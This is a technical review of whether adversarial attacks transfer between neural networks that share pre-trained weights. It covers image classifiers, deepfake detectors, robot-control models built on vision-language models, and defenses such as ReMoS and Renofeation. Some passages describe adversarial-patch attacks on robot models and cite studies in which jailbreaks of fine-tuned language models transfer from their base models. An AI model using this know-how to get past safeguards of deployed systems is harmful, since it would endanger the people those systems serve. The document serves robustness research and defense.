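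A weaker form of the view is still possible, that networks learn the same fragile patterns if their architectures and training methods are also similar. The four ordinary networks all had different architectures, so Wang and colleagues did not test whether ordinary networks that differ only in random seed have similar maps. The ten-seed experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that they might, because attacks on images transferred well, although the changes to the images were much larger.

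In another experiment, they attacked systems that answer questions about images, all with the same language model but different image encoders. One encoder was the pre-trained network CLIP, and the other three were versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned with adversarial training to resist attacks. Attacks made using the original CLIP succeeded 35% of the time on its own system, but at most 0.6% of the time on the others. Attacks transferred between the three fine-tuned encoders 6% to 12% of the time, and in some pairs they succeeded nearly as often as direct attacks. Starting from the same weights therefore doesn't guarantee that attacks on the pre-trained network will transfer. The shared starting weights might still help explain why attacks transfer between the fine-tuned encoders, so that transfer may not be due to adversarial training alone.

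### What the view predicts for transferred networks

A developer can fine-tune a network on flowers without using any ImageNet photographs. Fragile patterns from ImageNet can then reach the new network only through the inherited weights or features, unless the flower photographs contain the same patterns. If they did, a network trained from scratch on flowers should learn them too. But in the study by Zhang, Sang and colleagues, patterns that fooled the pre-trained network barely affected networks trained from scratch. So the relevant data is probably the pre-training data, and the data view needs some form of inheritance to explain why the attacks also fool fine-tuned networks.

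The shared-data view still makes a prediction that the weight-similarity explanation does not. Suppose two networks, A and B, have the same architecture and train on ImageNet in the same way, but start from different random weights. A third network, C, trains on very different images. A developer then fine-tunes A for a new task. If attacks transfer because of shared data, attacks made on B should fool the fine-tuned network almost as often as attacks made on A, and both should work better than attacks made on C. If they transfer because of similar weights, attacks made on A should work much better than attacks made on B.

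The attack couldn't be one that targets a single neuron, for the same reason as with retrained networks. If the pattern Crawford and colleagues found also holds for fine-tuned networks, and A's particular flaws survive fine-tuning, A's advantage over B should be greatest when the cap allows only very small changes and should shrink as the cap rises.

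## Do attacks transfer better between networks with the same starting weights?

Attacks can transfer between networks that never shared any weights, such as the classifiers Katzir and Elovici trained from different random starting weights. It is harder to establish whether shared starting weights make transfer more likely.

A direct test would change only the starting weights of the network used to make the attack. Researchers have usually changed something else at the same time, so interpreting their success rates requires knowing what they held constant.

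### Fine-tuned and independent pairs of digit classifiers

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of network pairs and used one network in each pair, the source, to attack the other, the target. In independent pairs, each network started from random weights and trained on its own data set. In fine-tuned pairs, the target started from the source's final weights. In common-ancestor pairs, both networks started from a third network's weights and then trained separately. The two networks in a pair always had the same architecture and classes. The attack was a single step along the source's input gradient.

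In one experiment, the target was trained on only 74 images of handwritten digits from the USPS data set. The source had been trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and the common ancestor on 604,000 photographs of house numbers. Under attack with a cap equivalent to about 16/255, the independent target's accuracy stayed above 80%, while the common-ancestor target's fell to 70.6% and the fine-tuned target's to 17.5%.

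Zhang and colleagues thought that comparing these accuracies might be unfair, because fine-tuning also made networks harder to attack directly. On MNIST, for example, a network trained from scratch kept 50.9% accuracy under a direct attack, while one fine-tuned from the house-number network kept 85.0%. They therefore defined a measure of transfer, γ, that compares the two kinds of attack on the same target:

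γ = (accuracy under the transferred attack − accuracy under a direct attack) / accuracy under a direct attack.

If a direct attack leaves a network with 50% accuracy and a transferred attack leaves it with 80%, γ is 30/50, or 0.6. A lower γ means the transferred attack comes closer to matching the direct one, and γ was usually lower for fine-tuned and common-ancestor pairs than for independent pairs.

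However, γ can fall even when the transferred attack does no extra harm. For example, if fine-tuning raises accuracy under a direct attack from 50% to 80% while accuracy under the transferred attack stays at 80%, γ drops from 0.6 to zero. The plain accuracies are better evidence, and in the USPS experiment they also suggest that attacks transfer better between networks with a common origin.

For the fine-tuned USPS network, γ was below zero, so the attack made on the source did more damage to the target than the attack made on the target itself. This can happen only because a single gradient step is a weak attack. The best direct attack can never do less damage than a transferred one, because someone with full access to the target could always reuse the source's altered images.

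The larger problem is that the pairs differed in their data as well as their starting weights. The independent target was trained on only 74 images. The fine-tuned target was trained on new images too, but it started from the weights of a source trained on 60,000 images, so it shared most of its training data with the source. The common-ancestor pair also shared the house-number photographs. Either the shared weights or the shared data could explain why attacks did more damage in these pairs. With so few new images, fine-tuning may also have barely changed the source's weights, which would make this an unusually easy case for the attacker.

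Common ancestry did not improve transfer on every task. When the source trained on house numbers, the target on computer-generated digits and the ancestor on MNIST, γ was higher for the common-ancestor pair than for the independent pair. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handwritten digits are too different from the coloured images in the other two data sets. The source also trained on ten times as many images as the ancestor, which could have erased much of what the pair had in common.

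Attacks transferred better when the source and target had similar training data, even when every target inherited its source's weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two networks to read MNIST digits, one from a network trained on house numbers and the other from a network trained on USPS digits, which look much more like MNIST. Both sources had trained on 5,000 images. Attacks transferred better from the USPS network. Its weights may have needed less adjustment, so this result doesn't separate the effect of data from that of weights either, but it does show that the effect of common origin varies.

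### What the pre-trained weights are worth to an attacker

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They built 352 image classifiers from 21 public networks that had been pre-trained without class labels, for example by guessing the colours of a grey image or putting an image's shuffled pieces back in order. They trained either all the weights or only the new layers, and added either one new layer or three, which made four tuning techniques. The new tasks came from four data sets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, Pets and Flowers.

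They then attacked each classifier using the others built from the same pre-trained network, in about 20,000 comparisons, to find out what an attacker gains from knowing how a target was tuned. The attacks lost the most effectiveness when the attacker had wrongly guessed whether the developer trained all the weights or only the new layers. Using the wrong data set mattered somewhat less, and getting the number of new layers wrong mattered least.

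Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that used only the pre-trained network, running PGD to turn an image's features as far as possible from their original direction. This worked better than almost all the attacks built on fine-tuned stand-ins for the target, and came fairly close to attacks on the target itself. Similarly, *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that when deepfake detectors keep their pre-trained layers frozen, knowing those layers was often enough for nearly as much success as a direct attack. But freezing the layers preserves both weights and features, so that result fits the weight-similarity and shared-feature views equally well.

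Arakelyan and colleagues claim that having the pre-trained weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about the target. They tested this with a 50-layer network pre-trained using a method called SwAV, from which they made two sets of classifiers. Each classifier had a twin in the other set, trained on the same data with the same tuning technique. The twins differed only in batch size, the number of images processed at each training step, which was enough to give them different final weights. The researchers attacked each target once using its twin and once using the pre-trained network alone. On average, attacks made using the pre-trained network worked at least as well as those made using the twin.

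This result is useful, but it doesn't support the claim as stated, because the twins also started from the SwAV weights. The experiment compares having the pre-trained weights alone with having both the weights and the full tuning recipe, and shows that the recipe adds little. An attacker who knew everything except the weights would have to pre-train another network with SwAV from a new random start and then fine-tune it. The researchers did not try this.

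The study's success rates count all mistakes, including those on images that the target would have misclassified without an attack, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. Averaged over the attacks, classifiers built from the study's two SwAV networks misclassified about 49% of images on CIFAR-10, 68% on CIFAR-100, 28% on Flowers and 45% on Pets. For networks pre-trained to guess colours, the averages on the two CIFAR data sets were between 88% and 99%, though poor accuracy on clean images might account for part of that.

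The attacks' advantage over a standard attack that queries the target also doesn't mean much, because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed that attack only ten queries per image. They note that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

Every source network in the study had the same pre-trained starting weights as its target, so the study cannot show how much sharing those weights improves transfer. It does show that transfer varies a lot among networks that share them. Attacks built on a stand-in network worked very well when the developer had trained only the new layers, and much less well when the developer had trained every layer.

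### Sixty deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* provides the best available evidence, because some of its pairs of networks share starting weights and others don't. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 networks to tell real pictures of faces from manipulated ones. They used six architectures, each pre-trained either on ImageNet or on recognising faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on one of five sets of deepfakes. Four of the sets contained a single type of manipulation, such as swapped faces, and the fifth combined all four. They tested attacks made on each network against every other network, which gave 3,540 pairs.

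The attacks were meant to make 2,000 manipulated images pass as authentic, with changes capped at 8/255. One was AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and the other was a Carlini and Wagner attack designed to withstand added noise and slight rotation, shifting or resizing. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detectors used to make them. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and the Carlini and Wagner attack 19.5%.

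To find out what makes a good source, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared a property with pairs that didn't, while holding the other listed properties of the source and target fixed. These are the average gains in success rate, in percentage points:

| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
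| Deepfake training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The last row compares pairs of different architectures within the same broad type (two convolutional networks or two transformers) to pairs of one convolutional network and one transformer. All eight gains were statistically significant.

None of these rows measures the effect of shared starting weights. Two detectors with the same architecture start from different weights if one was pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on face recognition, and two with different architectures can't have the same weights even if both were pre-trained on ImageNet. Only detectors that match in both architecture and pre-training start from the same weights. Each detector has four such partners, which makes 240 of the 3,540 pairs.

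The pre-training figures are weaker evidence for the weight-similarity explanation than they might seem, because 750 of the 870 comparisons behind them involve detectors with different architectures. The gain of 21 points under the Carlini and Wagner attack must therefore come largely from pairs with no weights in common. It fits better with the idea that networks develop similar weaknesses from similar pre-training and keep many of them after fine-tuning. The two kinds of pre-training differed in their tasks as well as their images, so the gain may not be due to the images alone.

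The paper gives no average for the 240 pairs with the same starting weights, but its other averages narrow down the answer for AutoAttack. The 1,800 pairs with different kinds of pre-training averaged a success rate between 2% and 3%. Only 300 of these pairs have the same architecture. Those 300 could have averaged at most 18% (3% × 1,800/300), which would require the overall average to be 3% and every success to come from them.

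The gain of 22.3 points for sharing an architecture averages 90 comparisons. In 40 of them the source and target had the same kind of pre-training, and in 50 they didn't. If architecture added 18 points in each of the 50, it must have added about 28 in each of the 40 to produce the overall average. If it added nothing in the 50, it must have added about 50 points in the 40. All the pairs with the same kind of pre-training, whatever their architectures, averaged 12%. Putting these figures together gives the following estimates for AutoAttack:

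| Source and target | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and pre-training, so the same starting weights | 35% to 55% |
| Same architecture, different pre-training | at most 18% |
| Same pre-training, different architecture | 5% to 8% |

Matching in both respects therefore helps far more than matching in only one. The deepfake training data can't explain this, because detectors that start from the same weights always trained on different deepfakes. Shared starting weights are an obvious explanation, and the gap of at least about 17 points between the first two rows would be large enough to matter in practice.

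However, changing the pre-training changes not only the starting weights but also the images and task the network first learned from and, in this study, the learning rates and pixel scaling. Two networks with the same architecture might learn nearly the same weaknesses from ImageNet even if they started from different random weights. The study has no such pairs, because all the ImageNet detectors with a given architecture started from the same set of weights. The gap could therefore come from shared weights, or from identical architectures tending to learn the same things from the same images.

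The same calculation is inconclusive for the Carlini and Wagner attack, because the published averages are consistent with either a large advantage for shared starting weights or almost none.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity. Detectors with the same architecture may respond alike to very specific small changes, which AutoAttack can exploit, while detectors with similar training may rely on the same patterns in the images. The researchers didn't measure input gradients or features, so this is a guess, but it fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that random crops and rotations undid most attacks that exploited the flaws of a single network. An attack designed to survive rotation would have to exploit something more networks have in common instead of those flaws.

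Mamede and colleagues also tested how well attacks work without a closely matched source. For each target, they excluded every source with the same architecture and every source whose training data included all of the target's deepfakes. That left 30 to 40 sources, none of which had the target's starting weights. With two attacks per source, they had 60 to 80 altered versions of each image. On average, at least one version fooled the target for 64.5% of images. The figure was 62.6% with the Carlini and Wagner attack alone and 29.7% with AutoAttack alone.

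That 64.5% is an upper limit for an attacker who gets no feedback from the target, because they wouldn't know which version to use. It is also lower than one might expect from 60 attempts, which would fool the target on 95% of images if each had an independent 5% chance of success. Some images are evidently hard to attack from many different sources, much as some images in Katzir and Elovici's experiments were hard to attack whatever the target.

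When Mamede and colleagues allowed all 59 other detectors as sources, the average rose to 96.4%. Some of the increase probably comes from including more closely related detectors, but some also comes from having more attempts.

Two problems limit how far these results generalise. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not tell how much the success rates vary between training runs. Many detectors were also not very good. On a test with all four types of manipulation, their average score for ranking manipulated images above authentic ones was 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors that are often unsure may be easier to fool, whichever network the attack was made on.

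### Robot-control models and their ancestors

Common origin also seems to matter in much larger systems. Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions, and developers usually make them by fine-tuning a public model that handles images and text. Pang, Feng and colleagues (*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, 2026) attacked several of these models using only the public model. The attacker adds a patch that covers 5% of the camera image. Pixels inside the patch can change by any amount, so the patch is visible, unlike the changes in a capped attack.

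The main target was OpenVLA, which descends from a public model called Prismatic-7B. Pang and colleagues made patches in the same way on Prismatic-7B and on two other public models, then measured how many simulated tasks the robot completed. A lower figure means a more successful attack:

| Patch in OpenVLA's view | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| Random noise | 49.0% |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | 48.7% |
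| Made on LLaVA-1.5 7B | 43.8% |
| Made on Prismatic-7B, the ancestor | 33.2% |

The random patch is the right baseline because blocking part of the view causes many failures by itself. Against it, the ancestor's patch lowered the robot's task completion rate by almost 16 percentage points, while PaliGemma's made practically no difference. The effect of LLaVA's patch was in between. LLaVA uses a language model from the same family as OpenVLA's but processes images with a different component. The ancestor's patches also worked on a second descendant, UniVLA, which completed 46.0% of tasks with the patch, 67.6% with random noise and 93.1% with no patch.

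Pang and colleagues used the same target, tasks, patch size and attack method for each source model, but the source models had different architectures. Prismatic-7B is the only one with all of OpenVLA's main components, so its advantage could come from having the same design, the same weights or both. Separating these explanations would require another source model with the same design but separately trained components.

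Attacks designed on an ancestor don't always work on its descendants. Pang and colleagues also tested patches designed for PaliGemma-3B on π0.5, a robot-control model descended from it. π0.5 completed 96.6% of tasks normally, 94.6% with a random patch, and between 92% and 94% with the designed patches. They think the patches probably had little effect because fine-tuning changed a large share of PaliGemma's weights and because π0.5 chooses its movements by refining them over many steps, which may smooth out a patch's effect. They did not test these explanations separately.

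A patch made on OpenVLA, which is not an ancestor of π0.5, was more effective than the one made on the ancestor. It used an older method, suited to the task, that targets the robot's movements directly. It cut the completion rate to 87.7%, or to 82.9% when the researchers made it with a different set of robot images, though both rates are still high. Other kinds of attack can fail even between closely related saved versions of a single model.

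*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks meant to get past a fine-tuned language model's safeguards transferred far better from the pre-trained model it was built on than from other pre-trained models.

### Recognising descendants by their decision boundaries

Methods for detecting copied networks offer more indirect evidence. A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another, and an attack succeeds by pushing an image across that boundary. If a fine-tuned network keeps much of the pre-trained network's boundary, the same change to an image should often fool both.

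Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis*, used this idea to test whether one network descends from another. They start with an image and calculate a direction from the first network's input gradient. They then move the image in that direction until the first network changes its answer, and separately until the second network does. The image counts as a match if both networks gave it the same class at the start and the same new class after crossing their boundaries. The final score is

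(1 − average difference between the two distances) × share of images that match.

If 60 of 100 images match and the distances differ by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Tang and colleagues treated two networks as related if the score was above 0.35.

A match is much like a successful transferred attack, because the direction comes from one network and also changes the other's answer. It is stricter because both networks must switch to the same wrong class, but looser because the image can move by up to the full range of pixel values before the test counts as failed.

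The test was correct for 193 of 198 pairs (97%). It identified every network fine-tuned, pruned, compressed or adversarially trained from the other network in its pair, and it classified none of the 72 unrelated pairs as related. All five errors involved networks trained to copy another network's features. The test also identified all 14 networks transferred to a new task. For these, Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned the original network on the new task so that both networks had the same classes, then compared the two fine-tuned networks.

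These results suggest that descendants keep parts of the boundary that unrelated networks don't have. But we can infer little from them about how large those parts are, because Tang and colleagues removed test images that failed to match between a network and its slightly modified copies, as well as images that matched between unrelated networks. They did so partly because all the networks, related or not, share some stretches of boundary. An attack that crosses one of those stretches should transfer even between networks with no common origin.

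Unrelated networks can look alike to tests of relatedness. Tang and colleagues tried two older tests for comparison on 72 unrelated pairs. ModelDiff, which compares how networks respond to test inputs, wrongly classed 51 pairs as related, and SAC, which compares correlations between outputs, wrongly classed 65. The researchers had trained the unrelated networks from scratch, while the others descended from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so differences in their boundaries may partly reflect different data as well as different starting weights.

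### Necessary, helpful or neither

Attacks can transfer between networks that have no common origin. The pooled attacks on deepfake detectors did so, as did Gupta and colleagues' image attacks on networks trained from different random seeds. Even with a common origin, attacks can still fail to transfer, as happened with π0.5 and with the versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist attacks.

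Sharing starting weights probably does help attacks transfer. Across digit classifiers, deepfake detectors, robot-control models and language models, the attacks that worked best on a network were usually those made on its ancestor or close relatives. But shared pre-training data could also explain these results, and the robot and language-model comparisons are further confounded by differences in architecture. Adding a second ImageNet network for each architecture to the deepfake study, pre-trained from new random weights, would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the data.

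## What happens when the weights change but the features are kept

Fine-tuning passes on both weights and features, so separating their effects requires a network that has the features without the weights. Chin and colleagues made one by feature distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's features. Their method, DELTA-R, trains a randomly initialized ResNet-18 on the new task with DELTA's penalty on differences from the pre-trained network's features.

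These are its attack success rates, alongside those for ordinary DELTA, which starts from the pre-trained weights, and for retraining, which copies nothing:

| Data set | DELTA | DELTA-R | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 96% | 38% | 6% |
| Birds | 59% | 7% | 6% |
| Actions | 94% | 61% | 6% |
| Indoor scenes | 80% | 38% | 7% |
| Flowers | 44% | 14% | 3% |
| Average | 74% | 32% | 6% |

Removing the shared starting weights lowered the attacks' success rate on every data set, by 29 to 58 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, averaging 82% for DELTA-R and 83% for DELTA, so the drop is unlikely to be due to a difference in which images the networks got right.

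But copying the features also made networks much easier to attack than plain retraining did, except on Birds. On Actions, attacks succeeded 61% of the time against DELTA-R, which copies the features, and 6% of the time against plain retraining, although both networks started from random weights. DELTA-R was also more accurate there (77% against 52%), but, as with ordinary fine-tuning, that can explain only part of the gap. Even if the attacks had fooled the network on every extra image it classified correctly, the success rate would have risen only to about 36%. An attack made on a pre-trained network can therefore succeed more than half the time against a network that inherited none of its weights.

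DELTA-R also tests this attack more fairly than ordinary retraining does. Its penalty compares features one by one, so the copy should develop a similar first neuron for the attack to exploit, whereas a retrained network may not have one. Some of the gap between DELTA-R and retraining may therefore be specific to attacks on a single neuron.

### Why a copy can miss the weakness

The features probably changed along with the weights, so the drop from 74% to 32% may not be due to the weights alone. DELTA begins with the pre-trained network's exact features, while DELTA-R has to learn them from about 2,000 to 12,000 images, depending on the data set. Chin and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the two networks alike only on the training images, which are too few to make them alike everywhere.

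The earlier example of a pixel that is black in every training image shows how this could happen. Suppose a neuron in the pre-trained network has a weight of 0.5 on a normal pixel and 0.8 on the black one. A copy can learn the 0.5 by matching the neuron's activations, but it can't learn the 0.8, because the black pixel's value is always zero and its weight never affects those activations. If the copy's weight on the black pixel starts at −0.1, it stays there. The feature distance on clean images is zero, yet raising the black pixel to 0.5 adds 0.4 to the original neuron's input and subtracts 0.05 from the copy's.

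The drop is therefore consistent with both explanations, which in the example describe the same fact in different ways. The feature view is that the networks respond differently to altered images, while the initialisation version of the weight-similarity explanation is that DELTA-R lacks inherited weights that training on the new data would not have changed.

A copy trained from a random start may not match the original network closely, even after long training. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) trained copies to match the outputs of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The copies had the original's architecture, so a perfect match was possible. After 300 passes through the data, they gave the original's answer on only 79% of the training images, and 5,000 passes raised this to 83%.

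Starting closer to the original's final weights changed the outcome abruptly. Training still produced a poor copy when the starting mixture was 25% or less original weights and the rest random weights. At 37.5%, the copy ended up in the same loss basin as the original and agreed with it almost completely. The experiment included no attacks, but it suggests that pre-trained weights may help an attacker because they are the easiest way to get closely matching features, which would be one way to reconcile the two views.

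### Loosening the copy

Chin and colleagues wanted to keep DELTA-R's accuracy but remove its remaining vulnerability. Their full method, Renofeation ("re-training with noisy feature distillation"), starts from random weights and uses the same feature penalty as DELTA-R, then adds two techniques that make the network copy the pre-trained features less exactly.

One method is spatial dropout, which blanks out a random 10% of the feature maps (each holding one neuron's responses across the whole image) during training. Chin and colleagues reasoned that attacks exploit features that depend heavily on one another, and that a network that keeps losing random features is less likely to learn such combinations. The other method is stochastic weight averaging, which trains the network for 30,000 steps at a constant learning rate and then uses the average of the weights saved every 500 steps. Averaging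 tends to increase the error on training images while improving accuracy on new ones, so it should make the network copy the pre-trained features less closely without making it a worse classifier.

The method worked on all four architectures they tried, including MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for small devices. These are the attack success rates averaged over the five data sets:

| Architecture | DELTA | Renofeation | Retraining |
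|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74% | 7% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| ResNet-101 | 70% | 5% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 51% | 7% | 7% |

Average accuracy was only 1 to 2.5 points lower than with DELTA and at least 10 points higher than with retraining. The main exception was Dogs, where it fell from 84% to 78% on ResNet-18. The pre-trained network had already learned the breeds from ImageNet, and copying its features on a small share of the ImageNet photographs did not recover everything it had learned.

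Later experiments only partly reproduced the accuracy result. Zhang and colleagues found in the ReMoS experiments that DELTA-R and Renofeation were more accurate than retraining but less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, and did worse on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18. They gave every method 30,000 training steps, whereas Chin and colleagues used 90,000 for retraining. Networks that start from random weights may need the longer training.

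Chin and colleagues also measured how far each version's features were from the pre-trained network's. Every network in this table is a ResNet-18 that started from random weights, and each cell gives the feature distance followed by the attack success rate:

| Method | Dogs | Birds | Actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELTA-R | 0.70, 38% | 1.48, 7% | 0.72, 61% | 0.68, 38% | 0.56, 14% |
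| With dropout | 0.86, 18% | 1.57, 4% | 1.03, 19% | 0.89, 22% | 0.68, 7% |
| With weight averaging | 0.86, 13% | 1.63, 4% | 0.87, 24% | 0.82, 17% | 0.73, 3% |
| With both (Renofeation) | 1.00, 10% | 1.68, 3% | 1.06, 7% | 1.02, 11% | 0.81, 3% |

Within each data set, attacks generally succeed less often as feature distance grows. The exception is Indoor scenes, where the network with dropout is further from the pre-trained one than the network with weight averaging but is easier to attack. Feature distances are by far the largest on Birds, which may be why copying features restored so little of the attack's success there.

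Feature distance predicts attack success much less well across data sets. Flowers has the smallest distance in the table, 0.56, but a success rate of only 14%. Dogs, Actions and Indoor scenes have nearly equal distances under DELTA-R, but their success rates range from 38% to 61%. Chin and colleagues measured the distances on each data set's own training images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

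The techniques that increased the distance may also have weakened the attack in other ways. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) tested a similar attack on the same five data sets and found that adding dropout to ordinary fine-tuning of ResNet-18 cut the average error rate on malicious inputs from 79% to 44%. This attack exploits a network's reliance on individual neurons, which dropout discourages. A cleaner test would vary only the strength of the feature penalty in DELTA-R.

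Chin and colleagues did vary that strength in ordinary DELTA, which starts from pre-trained weights. Even at the best setting, the attack still succeeded often on Dogs, Actions and Indoor scenes. They also combined DELTA with dropout, weight averaging and adversarial training, and the attack still succeeded 33% of the time on average, compared with 7% for Renofeation. Starting from pre-trained weights evidently preserved something that these techniques did not fully remove.

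### Resetting the weights that the new task doesn't use

ReMoS instead keeps most of the pre-trained weights and resets mainly large ones that the new task rarely uses.

Each weight connects two neurons. Its usage is the number of the new task's images that activate the first neuron plus the number that activate the second. If one neuron is active on 300 images and the other on 100, the weight's usage is 400.

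ReMoS scores each weight by taking its usage rank, counted from least to most used, and subtracting its size rank, counted from smallest to largest. In a network with 1,000 weights, a weight that ranks 100th for usage and 950th for size scores −850, while one that ranks 900th for usage and 200th for size scores +700. ReMoS resets the lowest-scoring weights before fine-tuning.

In the original experiments, ReMoS cut errors from the penultimate-layer attack by about three quarters, with little loss of accuracy. It also cut errors by 63% for the broader attacks that activate many neurons.

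The 2023 rerun in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* found a smaller benefit on ResNet-18, partly because the original experiments had added dropout. It also introduced a method called SeaM, which searches directly for weights that the new task can do without. These are the average error rates on malicious inputs:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with dropout | ResNet-50 |
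|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79% | 44% | 66% |
| ReMoS | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| SeaM | 19% | 12% | 14% |

On ResNet-18, ReMoS roughly halved the error rate with or without dropout. It also reduced accuracy more than it had in the original experiments. Without dropout, accuracy fell from 80% to 74% with ReMoS, while SeaM kept it at 79%.

These results make it unlikely that the amount of weight change is what matters. ReMoS reset about 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 3% in ResNet-50, and SeaM removed about half in both networks. By contrast, pruning the smallest 80% of weights had not reduced the error rate at all.

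Counting weights slightly biases the comparison against the distance version, because resetting one large weight moves a network further than resetting many tiny ones. If the weights followed a bell curve, resetting the largest 3% would move the network by about 44% of the length of its weight vector, compared with the 59% estimated earlier for pruning. ReMoS would move it by at most 44%, because it doesn't always choose the largest weights. Real weights include more extreme values than a bell curve, which would narrow the gap and might reverse it. Even so, the two changes were of roughly similar length and had opposite effects on the attack.

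The location of the change is a more promising explanation. In ResNet-18, the weights that ReMoS reset had a greater total size in deeper layers. This is partly unavoidable because the deepest layers contain most of the network's weights. But those layers also feed the penultimate neurons that the attack exploits, and they detect complex patterns that a new task may not need. Resetting their weights could weaken the network's response to an altered image while barely changing its response to ordinary photographs.

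That would still fit both the feature view and the initialisation version, and neither set of experiments measured features before and after the reset. A useful control would reset weights of the same size that the new task uses often, then fine-tune until accuracy recovers. If attacks still succeeded against that network, the choice of weights would matter more than the distance.

Small weights may be more important in language models. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and the related model RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Pruning the smallest weights reduced errors on altered text by 24%, while ReMoS reduced them by 40%.

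### Copies trained on a network's answers

A network can also learn to behave like another without access to its weights or features. Someone who wants to steal a classifier might send it images, record its predictions, and train a new network on both. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for attacks that would expose such copies. They call an adversarial example "conferrable" if it fools the original and its copies but not networks trained independently.

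They started with a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained 18 copies on its answers and 18 independent networks on the true labels, and searched for changes to images that maximise

share of copies fooled × (1 − share of independent networks fooled).

Here a network counts as fooled only if it gives the altered image the same wrong class as the original network does. An image that fools 90% of the copies and 20% of the independent networks scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

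Lukas and colleagues tested the altered images on five new copies and five new independent networks. With changes capped at 0.01, the images fooled the copies 85% of the time and the independent networks 42% of the time. With a cap of 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. The images therefore fool independent networks more often than the definition suggests, especially when the changes are large. Lukas and colleagues think similar classes partly explain this, because any network that misclassifies a cat is likely to call it a dog.

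These copies started from random weights, so they shared none with the original. The training images can't explain the gap either, since the copies and the independent networks learned from the same images. The difference was that the copies were trained on the original network's answers instead of the true labels from the data set. When Lukas and colleagues replaced more of those answers with true labels, the copies became harder to fool.

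A second experiment, on small versions of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, allows a rough comparison with networks that did inherit weights. With alterations capped at 0.15, the altered images fooled a ResNet-20 copy trained from scratch 97% of the time and versions fine-tuned from the original's weights 82% to 100% of the time. An independent ResNet-20 gave the same wrong answers 47% of the time. Copies with other architectures, which couldn't have shared the original's weights, were fooled 76% to 99% of the time.

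Inheriting weights therefore added little here beyond the effect of copying the answers. However, the search favoured copies by design, because it used a group of them to choose the changes. Most rates were also too close to 100% to reveal a modest advantage from inheriting weights. Attacks that don't select for copies may not find the shared weakness at all. An older method that uses images close to the original's decision boundary fooled copies 17.6% of the time and independent networks 16.3%.

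Starting weights did matter in one case. The attack mostly failed against a copy that started from a different pre-trained network and was trained to reproduce the original's answers on CIFAR-10 images. The copy passed 80% accuracy after a single pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suspect this was too little training for it to pick up the original's weaknesses. The attack did fool another copy that also started from a different pre-trained network but was trained on a different set of images.

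*Model Mimic Attack* (2024) trains a copy on a network's outputs until the two nearly match on every image tried. It proves, under several assumptions, that a finite number of rounds will produce an attack that also fools the original. For language models, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that training one model on harmless answers from a separately developed model made the two models' features more similar and helped attacks transfer between them.

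Two other studies tested whether copies resemble the original more closely if they share its random starting weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often copies agreed with the original on one-step adversarial examples, which were made on the original from small pictures of clothing. They agreed on 65.3% of the examples when they shared starting weights and 67.1% when they shared nothing. Agreement rose to 73.6% only when the copies also saw the training images in the same order, and so followed nearly the same path through training. These aren't attack success rates, because agreement includes cases where both networks answer correctly.

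Likewise, in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, copies agreed with the original on about 77% of test images whether or not they shared its random starting weights. Sharing those weights raised feature similarity by only about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. If starting weights help attacks transfer to fine-tuned networks, it is probably because they hold what the network learned in pre-training, rather than because the two networks share a starting point.

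### Equal features at different weight distances

None of these experiments compares networks whose features are equally far from the pre-trained network's but whose weights are at different distances from it. DELTA and DELTA-R come closest, but their features probably differ too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of the weights.

A proper test would fine-tune one group of networks from the pre-trained weights and train another from random weights to copy the pre-trained network's features. The second group would need far more images than the new task provides, perhaps all of ImageNet without its labels. Researchers could save versions throughout training and vary the strength of the feature penalty, then pair networks from the two groups that have the same feature distance and similar accuracy. They would have to align the neurons' order and scale before measuring weight distance.

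The comparison should also use ordinary PGD on the correct class alongside the single-neuron attack, so that the result doesn't depend on whether one neuron was copied accurately. If attacks succeeded equally often against both networks in a pair, weight distance would have no effect beyond its effect on features. If they succeeded more often against the fine-tuned network, the inherited weights would be helping the attacks in a way that the feature measurements had missed.

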